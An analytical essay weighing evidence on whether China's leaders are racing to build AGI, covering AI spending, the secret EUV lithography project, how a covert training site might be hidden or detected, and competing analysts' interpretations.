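Wu still seemed to have faith in AI that week. He said Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese computing power, and that its spending would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Caixin reports that after 2027 Alibaba expects to rely mainly on its own chips for new AI computing. Alibaba had lost a source of chips, so an analyst who saw only a lower target might wrongly conclude that the company expected less from AI.

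Money is a less serious limit for the largest Chinese companies. Alibaba (2026) reported that it still had 488 billion yuan, about $73 billion, in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September. ByteDance sought a $20 billion loan and received offers of more than $30 billion, so it increased the loan to $29.6 billion. But neither company could match Amazon's $220 billion for long, and both answer to investors who want a return. Alibaba's shares had fallen about 40 per cent in 2026 by the time it published its results.

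The gap therefore depends on the companies' profits, their access to chips and what private investors expect, and China's leaders control only some of these. They can restrict imports of foreign chips, as they have done, or tell state-owned companies to invest more, but they can't give Alibaba a customer base like Amazon's. A government that expected AGI soon could try to make up the difference with public money. Beijing hasn't, which is some evidence that it isn't racing to build AGI. But the size of private American spending adds little to that evidence, because no government has spent nearly as much on AI.

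American politicians talk about AI as a race much more openly than Chinese leaders do. ChinaTalk quotes the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, warning of an "AI arms race". Yet the federal government spends only about $15 billion a year on chips and AI research, about an eighth of the $122 billion it would take to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. This doesn't show that nobody in Washington expects AGI soon, because leaders who do expect it can leave most of the spending to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

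## Could a large AGI programme be hidden?

Governments often leave their most sensitive projects out of published budgets. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project while knowing almost nothing about it, and China's 1956 science plan referred to the atomic bomb only indirectly. If China's leaders had decided to race to AGI, they might keep the main effort secret too, and the grants, funds and data-centre plans they publish would be a poor guide to what they expect. This is a realistic concern because China recently kept a large technology project secret for years.

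### The secret lithography project

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, for about $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

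The central government runs the project as part of a chip strategy under Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi who heads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on it, and Huawei's chief executive briefs senior leaders. This arrangement resembles the commission that ran the bomb programme much more closely than anything China has announced for AI does.

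The team included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers from ASML. Recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use the aliases at work, even with former colleagues they recognised. Huawei kept its teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the work. Many slept on site during the week, and those with sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones. Some parts came from old ASML machines on the second-hand market, and intermediary companies sometimes hid the real buyer.

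Huawei's recruiters were approaching ASML's staff by 2020, so parts of the effort may have stayed secret for about five years. The prototype was finished in early 2025, but the public did not learn of it until December. In April, ASML's chief executive still said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

The project left traces. A former ASML department head and his team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Another institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. But Reuters learned that there was a working prototype only from people with inside knowledge.

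Journalists have since uncovered more of China's lithography industry, including its work on older types of machine. Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* used company and recruitment records to show that two lithography firms share an address in Shanghai. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei is funding such suppliers and pushing their machines into SMIC's factories. In October 2026 a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed to foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Later that month, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) described China as openly promoting its progress.

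The project shows that published budgets can miss one of Beijing's top priorities. In this case, Beijing chose to concentrate people and secrecy on a machine for making chips. One of Reuters' sources said the aim was to get the United States "100% kicked out" of China's supply chains, which directly supports the self-reliance explanation. Leaders who expected AGI by 2028 would gain little from a machine that might produce its first chips in 2030, although they could also pay for a secret AI programme.

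### What a training site would give away

A frontier AI programme would be much harder to hide than the EUV prototype, which fits on one factory floor, because the programme needs so many chips in operation at once. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how inspectors might find secret AI sites if countries agreed to limit AI development. The table's figures come from that paper, except for the power needed by the largest site, which comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

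| H100 equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual, since the machines fit in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a fairly small building |
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Cooling and power equipment on an industrial scale |

Data centres are recognisable in satellite photographs mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, detection software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can usually find a site with 10,000 H100 equivalents if nobody is trying to hide it. They don't rule out that a government could hide even a site with 100,000, though they think it would be difficult.

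A state could hide a large data centre in several kinds of places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train a model on 100,000 H100 equivalents under the sea, but that repairs would be so difficult that only secrecy could justify the expense. A mine would make maintenance easier, and an ordinary industrial building would be simpler still, because lorries and workers arriving at a factory attract little attention. The site could have its own power supply. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100 equivalents.

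A military base could also provide cover for an AGI programme, because its military purpose would explain the guards, fences and digging. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests that a command complex under construction in south-west Beijing could hide an AGI data centre. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground building. A nearby lake could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. His argument shows that the site would be suitable, but so would many other large military sites.

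A large AGI programme may be easiest to hide in a publicly known data centre. Satellites can show the size of a telecom company's building but not what the chips inside are doing. Epoch AI acknowledges on its website, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. China Mobile's enormous new data centre parks could therefore contain a secret training cluster among ordinary cloud servers. Universities could hide small experiments and the early design of a model, but few could explain a sudden demand for 100 megawatts of power.

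None of these disguises would work well at the scale of the largest American site, which has nearly 1.5 million H100 equivalents. A Chinese site with the same computing power, using Huawei chips as efficient as those at Horinger, would need about 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Its power lines and cooling plant would be visible in satellite images, so officials could still call it a commercial data centre but couldn't hide that it existed.

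### Missing chips and missing people

China probably has enough unaccounted-for chips to fill a secret site of 100,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Huawei had also sold 910Cs equivalent to about 480,000 H100s by March 2026, not counting those at Ulanqab and Horinger. Most of these 910Cs are probably in ordinary company data centres, but no public record shows where they all are.

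Collecting the chips would risk exposure, though. Two alleged smuggling schemes account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100 equivalents in the cases Epoch AI documented, and both became public through prosecutors or journalists. Many of the other sellers deal in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time. If a state buyer took several hundred thousand chips, Chinese companies would also have far fewer, and they would notice the shortage even if they didn't know the cause.

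A secret programme would need people who know how to train frontier models, and most of those in China work at a few well-known labs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. If 50 researchers left DeepSeek and their names vanished from new papers, rival companies trying to hire them would soon notice. The lithography project avoided some of this attention by recruiting retired engineers, but there are few retired experts in large language models. The state could instead leave researchers in their jobs and give their lab secret work, but one of them might talk.

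### What the armed forces buy

If the People's Liberation Army (PLA) were leading an AGI effort, there might be signs of it in its contracts. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analysed 338 companies, universities and institutes that won AI-related military contracts. Universities close to the defence industry and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the top suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were firms that reported no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts, about three each.

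This pattern fits an army buying many separate tools better than one building a single general model. A frontier training programme would probably have a few very large contracts for chips, power and buildings. The PLA also has less reason to train its own general model when it can download one from DeepSeek or Moonshot and adapt it. But published contracts cover only the military spending that officials are willing to reveal, so they are weak evidence about the most secret projects.

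The trade in restricted chips is harder to interpret. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found Nvidia chips bundled into larger contracts and supplied through companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. A secret programme might hide chips in larger purchases like this, but the documented quantities are small. C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million, or little more than 500 chips at about $25,000 each. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists uses for such chips in China ranging from medicine to weapons and the surveillance of minorities and dissidents, none of which requires AGI.

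### Taking over private chips in a crisis

A government that expected AGI might not want a hidden training site, because the site would compete with the country's best labs for scarce chips and researchers. Leaders could instead let DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance do the work, and prepare to take control if AGI began to look close or a war started.

The state has much of what it would need to take over existing computing capacity. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows it to requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has ordered a mobilisation. The national computing network's monitoring platform would help officials find the chips. State-owned companies run many of the data centres, and private companies already follow instructions about which chips and investors to accept.

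Beijing could also take control in smaller steps that don't require seizing chips. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes fictional scenarios in which a Chinese model is as good at hacking as Mythos, a powerful model from the American lab Anthropic. In one, the government quietly introduces stricter licensing, with tests of each new model's hacking abilities. In another, Ding Xuexiang hints in a speech that companies should share their breakthrough models.

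Beijing would gain less computing power from a sudden takeover than the national totals suggest. The three Chinese sites compared earlier together have about 236,000 H100 equivalents, or 16 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site. The three sites use different chips, and engineers might need months to make them work together on one model. Companies would lose the cloud services they depend on. Beijing also couldn't requisition the chips that Chinese labs rent in Malaysia.

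A takeover plan would cost almost nothing until leaders used it, so spending data can't rule it out. But it would be only weak evidence that leaders expected AGI soon, because governments prepare for many events they think unlikely, and a list of data centres would be just as useful in a war over Taiwan. A large secret training site would be much stronger evidence.

### Why finding nothing is only moderate evidence

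Researchers who look for data centres in public sources don't search all of China. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through news, satellite images and its own earlier research, so it could easily miss an unannounced one. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Intelligence agencies can see much more, but they may keep what they find secret.

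Even a good search would reveal more about whether a secret programme exists than about what leaders believe. Suppose, as before, that 200 out of 1,000 governments expect AGI soon. Suppose also that 30 per cent of these run a secret training programme, and that 2 per cent of the other 800 run one as insurance. Then 60 governments in the first group and 16 in the second would have a programme, or 76 in total. If outsiders found half of these, 38 would remain hidden among the 962 governments where the search found nothing. The chance that one of those governments had a secret programme would be about 4 per cent, down from nearly 8 per cent before the search.

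Finding no programme would lower the chance that leaders expected AGI soon only from 20 per cent to about 18, because most leaders who expected it would not have had a programme to find. Even if outsiders could find nine programmes out of ten, the chance would still be about 16 per cent. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but the drop would be small whenever many leaders who expected AGI soon would rely on private labs or wait.

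Webster rightly says that a government committed to a covert AGI programme would try to conceal the evidence. This makes the lack of evidence less informative, but it isn't a reason to suspect that such a programme exists. Wrongly suspecting one can be dangerous too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had largely driven the rush to build the bomb. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

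## How do analysts read the spending?

Outsiders have found no secret AGI programme, so analysts mostly argue about spending and policies that anyone can see. Some read them as a race to AGI, and others as an effort to spread AI through the economy. Still others think Beijing hasn't made up its mind.

### The case for a race

The fullest argument that China is racing to build AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an October 2025 article by Johnson for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Johnson calls AGI a top-priority project and says the party's approach has two "inseparable pillars": breakthroughs in general models and wide use of AI across the economy. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards. It expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into working systems on a large scale.

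If Johnson is right, the lack of a giant state laboratory or training cluster is much less surprising, because companies would be doing that work.

But governments divide the work like this for many technologies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in China Leadership Monitor that great powers compete mainly through how well they spread general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and that AI is probably such a technology. A government that agreed with him would also pay for computing centres and standards, and would want good Chinese models, whether or not it expected AGI.

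Johnson argues that the two pillars support each other. Use in the real economy brings in money and political support, and frontier research brings independence from foreign technology. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats hospital software as proof that Beijing doesn't care about AGI. But it doesn't show that Beijing does care, because a country that only wanted better hospitals and factories would also have both pillars. A decision that helped the frontier labs while hurting other users would be better evidence. The rule that state-funded data centres must use Chinese chips does nearly the opposite, because the labs prefer Western chips for training.

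Johnson relies heavily on official documents. The 2017 AI plan mentions general AI models and theory, and in 2018 Xi told the Politburo that scientists should venture into uncharted areas of AI. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the initiative and "win the advantage". As far as the published accounts show, neither speech used the term AGI, but Johnson argues that the party's usual phrase, "new-generation AI", has included general intelligence since 2017.

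Counting every mention of "new-generation AI" as a mention of AGI is too broad. The AI megaproject is officially called "New Generation AI", and it funded work on container ports and livestock disease.

Johnson's reading of the "AI+" plan of August 2025 has the same problem. He says the plan made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but that is his term for the plan's targets, which are for the use of agents and intelligent devices. A country could meet those targets with the models it already has.

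His local examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. In December 2023 Ulanqab held a "general AI" competition that drew more than 120 companies, and Anhui province helped run another with over 300 teams. Both competitions were for innovative applications, and Anhui offered some winners large subsidies if they set up in the province. Local officials were probably trying to attract businesses.

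Johnson also cites a September 2025 speech in which Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a certainty. He takes it as a sign that the "Party-state" considers AGI attainable and necessary. But Alibaba is a private company, and its ambitions aren't party policy, though the party may well have liked the speech.

### The case for industrial upgrading

ChinaTalk published a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic on 2 April 2025 and judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. Besides the spending, it looked at how officials treated DeepSeek. While preparing his annual report, Premier Li Qiang consulted DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. The final text mentioned the AI+ initiative, wide use of large models, and phones and computers with AI. The Skeptic concludes that if Liang had asked for a push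 towards AGI, he didn't get it.

Two of the Skeptic's other points are less convincing. The first is Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China would not join in "unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy. Later Reuters reporting supports him, since Ding was overseeing the chip strategy that included the secret lithography project.

The Skeptic also notes that Baidu showed its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to release it to the general public. Regulators were therefore willing to delay a product for political control. The delay is weaker evidence about whether China's leaders expect AGI, because a lab can keep training better models while it waits for permission to release an old one.

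Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, made a more systematic case in February 2026. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, starts from a puzzle. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba all talk openly about reaching AGI, yet their government rarely does. He offers three explanations:

- Many people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI soon. Even the heads of AI companies avoid the very short timelines common in America, and a senior DeepSeek researcher who warned about AI taking over human work spoke of 10 to 20 years.
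- Chinese experts don't assume that the first country to reach AGI wins everything. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, argues that Chinese teams can quickly copy a method once someone else has shown that it works.
- Beijing treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. The AI+ initiative closely resembles the "Internet+" plan of 2015, and, as Chan writes, "Nobody 'won' the internet."

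All three would explain why Beijing isn't racing, but they imply different things about what its leaders expect. The first and third suggest the leaders don't expect AGI soon. The second is compatible with expecting it, since they could be planning to copy American discoveries. So someone could accept Chan's whole case against a race and still be unsure what Xi expects.

Chan, like ChinaTalk, cites the 2023 *People's Daily* article to show that officials use *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a modest sense, but the article is poor evidence for either side. The passage he translates says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalise as people do. That definition is close to the American idea of AGI, which supports Chan's critics, but the passage's example, a system that combines text, images and speech, fits his more modest reading.

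In a March piece for Brookings, Chan argued that Chinese companies are racing in other ways, to make AI more efficient, get more people to use it and build it into physical products. Moonshot, for example, trained a leading model to work with 4-bit numbers, which need far less memory than the usual 16-bit ones. Chinese models had also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Chan calls this a fundamentally different bet on how AI will shape the future.

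The efficiency race is the least persuasive of these alternatives to AGI. A lab that wanted AGI but couldn't buy enough chips would also work on efficiency, and Chan gives chip shortages as one cause of the race. Self-driving taxis and phones that order dinner support his argument better, since they do little to bring AGI closer unless AGI turns out to need experience of the physical world.

Local subsidies add some support to the upgrading case. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs, reports that Hangzhou offers 1 million yuan to a company that makes its model freely available and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. This is one city's policy, but Hangzhou is home to DeepSeek, so its officials have more reason than most to be impressed by frontier research.

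Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke found no sign of a Manhattan Project-style investment in China, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, September 2025). They say most influential policy advisers in China see current AI as a step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there. They argue that the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation.

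The article's claim about advisers would be excellent evidence if it were documented, because it concerns what people near the leadership believe. But the article doesn't name the advisers or give their number. Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi, seems to disagree with the majority it describes.

### Which premises have failed?

Much of the upgrading case predates 2026, when the state invested in DeepSeek and planners published their forecasts for the computing network. The table compares the main premises of ChinaTalk's Skeptic with later events.

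| The Skeptic's premise, April 2025 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobody in China is building clusters of 100,000 chips | Three known sites have roughly that many or more |
| No major AI start-up is worth more than $3.3 billion, except perhaps DeepSeek | Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot have each reached at least $35 billion |
| DeepSeek has no outside investors | State-linked investors supplied nearly a fifth of the money in its first two rounds |
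| Chinese companies invest far less than American ones | Still true, though they invest much more than they did |
| Officials mostly talk about applications | Still true, but the new five-year plan also mentions AGI |
| The state isn't pooling resources for AGI | Still no public sign that it is |

The premises that failed were mostly about companies and private investors. The Skeptic said that China's real shortage was belief in AGI, because no investor was willing to bet heavily on it. That was reasonable in early 2025, but it is hard to defend now that investors have put 105.5 billion yuan into DeepSeek in a single round. The premises about the leadership have held up better, and they matter more for judging what Beijing expects.

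ChinaTalk also said the sign of a change would be the government or major investors "radically centralizing resources" while changing their tone in public. Investors have now concentrated a lot of money in two or three labs. The government has taken part, but it hasn't gathered chips or researchers into one project.

The state's investment in DeepSeek is a smaller problem for the upgrading case than it first appeared. In May 2026 Fortune wrote that the company's first outside investment had come "from the Chinese government", but the national AI fund supplied only 2 per cent of that round. An earlier Wire China article on government stakes interpreted the planned investment as "platform governance", a way to keep DeepSeek's work in line with national goals such as self-sufficiency. This is close to the oversight explanation, which fits the fund's small stake better than the larger state investment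 that autumn.

Chan wrote that if Beijing were sprinting towards AGI, it would import as many Nvidia H200s as possible, take over data centres to centralise computing power, and keep Chinese models secret to protect its lead. Beijing still limits chip imports, and there is no sign that it has taken over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres. But its policy on models may be changing, since officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the best ones.

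The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference in July, says that Xi again praised open source and that lab leaders reported no pressure to close their models. A contributor to DigiChina thinks it is unclear whether the talk of restrictions comes from worry about dangerous AI or about know-how leaking abroad. A government might want to stop leaks of any valuable technology, so even a ban on foreign downloads would be only moderate evidence of a sprint toward AGI.

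Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote only that China was not "presently" racing, and their point about Manhattan-style investment still holds. They also saw a private-sector law of April 2025 as a sign that the state might be relaxing its control of the economy. That reading has held up less well, because a year later regulators told several AI companies not to accept American money without approval, and state-owned companies have since become large investors in the labs. These changes affect who controls Chinese AI, but they are little evidence of whether China's leaders expect AGI.

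In 2026 The Wire China also published a rebuttal of the "not AGI-pilled" view ("AGI-pilled" means believing that AGI is coming soon). According to the article, the release of two very strong models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, shocked people who had taken Beijing's interest in deployment to mean that Chinese labs weren't trying to reach the frontier. This is a good answer to people who made that mistake, but Chan didn't make it, since the labs' ambition is half of his puzzle. Good models from private labs also don't show what the Politburo expects.

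The clearest revision of the upgrading case is a March 2026 guest essay in ChinaTalk itself, Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Qian says it has become harder to argue that China sees AI mainly as an economic tool. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for exploring routes to *tongyong rengong zhineng* and, in the next sentence, for developing *tongyong* large models. She argues that the planners wouldn't have listed the two separately if the first phrase only meant general-purpose models.

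Her reading of the term is probably right, but it is much less clear how much the planners care about AGI. They promise only to "explore" it, without a date or a budget. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and points out that AGI isn't in the plan's executive summary.

She also thinks many Chinese scientists have a different kind of AGI in mind. American labs mostly hope AI will learn to write the code for better AI, which could bring very fast progress. Several leading Chinese scientists put more faith in embodied AI. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo in April 2025.

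This complicates the upgrading case, because spending on robots could also be meant for AGI. But Qian doubts that officials see it that way. She thinks they probably support robots because they worry about low birth rates and a shrinking workforce. The scientists' version of AGI would also take much longer to build than the American one, so even a leader convinced by Zheng might not expect it within a few years.

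Qian warns against reading too much into words in either direction. Early in 2026 MiniMax said that AI was already writing 80 per cent of its new code, and a state-backed institute in Shanghai had earlier described a system that feeds its own experience back into training. Neither presented its work as the self-improvement that American labs talk about. If Chinese labs can do such work without mentioning AGI, counting mentions of AGI in speeches and plans is a poor way to measure their ambitions. It is probably a better measure of the leadership's ambitions, since officials write plans partly to tell the rest of the state what to do.

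### The case for hedging

If Beijing is curious about AGI but unconvinced, it might spend just enough to be able to move quickly later. The closest published statement of this view is an essay in American Affairs, which argues that the central government has not "yet decided on any single approach" and is supporting several at once. The essay describes three schools of thought in China. Some lab founders hope to reach AGI by enlarging language models, other researchers favor robots, and a third group compares AI to electricity and expects its benefits to come from many practical uses. According to the essay, the third group is perhaps the most influential, but there are also new reasons to think that party officials take superintelligence seriously.

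A government that can't decide is different from one that deliberately keeps its options open, so this isn't quite an argument for hedging. The stronger argument for hedging is that leaders think AGI might come soon but probably won't, so they let private companies pay for most frontier research and keep the means to step in later. China loses little by waiting, provided it can catch up with whoever builds AGI first, as Yao expects.

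This theory fits the spending well, but it would fit any budget. Low spending would mean Beijing is waiting, and rising spending would mean it is starting to use its option. The actual budget is therefore not evidence for the theory.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose state spending on frontier AI could be negligible, modest or very large, and a government interested only in industrial upgrading would have a 40 per cent chance of spending a modest amount. If the hedging explanation is so vague that all three amounts are equally likely under it, modest spending has only a one-in-three chance, so finding it slightly favours upgrading. If modest spending has an 80 per cent chance under hedging, the same finding doubles the odds of hedging relative to upgrading. But supporters of this sharper version would have to admit that they were probably wrong if spending were negligible or very large.

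Three kinds of evidence could count against a deliberate hedge. The first would be Beijing giving up the means to move quickly. Its limits on Nvidia chips look like an example, since a government that might suddenly need a huge cluster should want to stockpile the best chips. Supporters of the hedge interpretation could answer that Washington can cut off American chips at any time, so only Huawei's are dependable. That is plausible, but a hedge that relies on Huawei would be slow to build up and would help much more in 2030 than in 2027.

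The hedging explanation would also be weaker if leaders ignored important news about AI progress. A government that was hedging should spend more on frontier research when AGI looks closer. State investment in the labs grew quickly in 2026 as their models improved, but private investment grew too, and state investors may have just wanted part of a rising market. A more informative test would come if a lab somewhere showed that AI could do most of an AI researcher's work. If Beijing's support for frontier research hardly changed in the following year or two, the hedging explanation would be hard to defend.

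The third would be signs that nobody is in charge of the decision. A real hedge needs someone who watches for evidence and has the authority to act on it. Zheng's briefing is a small sign that the Politburo is watching. But the range of projects could also come from ministries and cities each doing what suits them, as they do with solar panels. That would look like a hedge even though nobody had planned one.

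### How a Chinese race became an American premise

American officials adopted the race reading before most of these articles appeared. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to a small group in the Biden administration, some of whom had previously researched existential risk. After ChatGPT's release, many in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. People who believed all three concluded that the United States had to stop China from building it first. The Wire China reports that this goal partly motivated the administration's chip export controls.

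The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took the idea of a race furthest in November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations to Congress, according to MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for "racing to" AGI, which implies that China is pursuing AGI too. But the report's general claim that the two countries are "neck and neck", quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, is about emerging technologies as a whole. It describes how advanced China is, and a country can be very advanced in batteries or even chatbots without its leaders expecting AGI.

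The commission's supporters could reply that they don't need to prove China is racing. If AGI would give its owner lasting dominance, even a 10 per cent chance that Beijing was racing might justify an expensive programme. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how Beijing would respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted, China may feel compelled to race even if it isn't doing so now. An American crash programme could therefore prompt China to start one of its own.

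Export controls have made China's spending harder to interpret. Washington restricted chip exports partly because it feared Chinese AGI, and Beijing responded by spending more on its own chips. An analyst who cites Big Fund III as proof that China is racing toward AGI is therefore partly measuring the effect of American policy.

The Trump administration has kept part of the premise. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe the administration as more sceptical of AGI but still committed to beating China in AI, and its AI plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. In April 2026, Chan told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in written testimony that copying from American models doesn't fully explain the progress of Chinese labs, which have made genuine innovations. On his account, Chinese labs may be a serious challenge even though their government isn't racing to AGI.

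### What counts as a "race"?

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "race" means. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". By this definition, China is in an AGI race only if its leaders are trying to build AGI first. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think there isn't yet a race to AGI, although they acknowledge that many American executives and some politicians want one.

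By the strict standard that Chan applies to Beijing's chip imports, the United States isn't sprinting either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that Washington has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a country determined to win wouldn't do.

Johnson uses "race" more loosely, to mean a contest between two political systems in which China has combined frontier research and practical use in one state-directed project. Chan's "multiple AI races" is looser still, because it doesn't require anyone to be pursuing AGI. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions whether there is a finish line that would give the first country to cross it a permanent advantage. Without one, "winning" would mean staying ahead year after year, as it does in most industries.

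Johnson and Chan agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Johnson says that China's pursuit of AGI is not a "quixotic moonshot", and Chan finds no "all-out, state-driven rush". Both accept that Chinese labs want AGI, that the state supports them and that officials care a great deal about practical use.

Analysts still disagree about whether China's top leaders consider AGI attainable and have made it a goal. Johnson says both are true, while Chan sees no official sign that the leaders think AGI is near. Qian takes a middle position. She thinks the planners now mean AGI when they use the term but are only exploring it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke disagree with Johnson about what the leaders' advisers believe. A better definition of "race" won't settle these disagreements, and more spending data may not either, because most of these analysts already accept roughly the same figures. Records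 of what scientists such as Zheng tell the Politburo, and of what its members ask them, would help much more.
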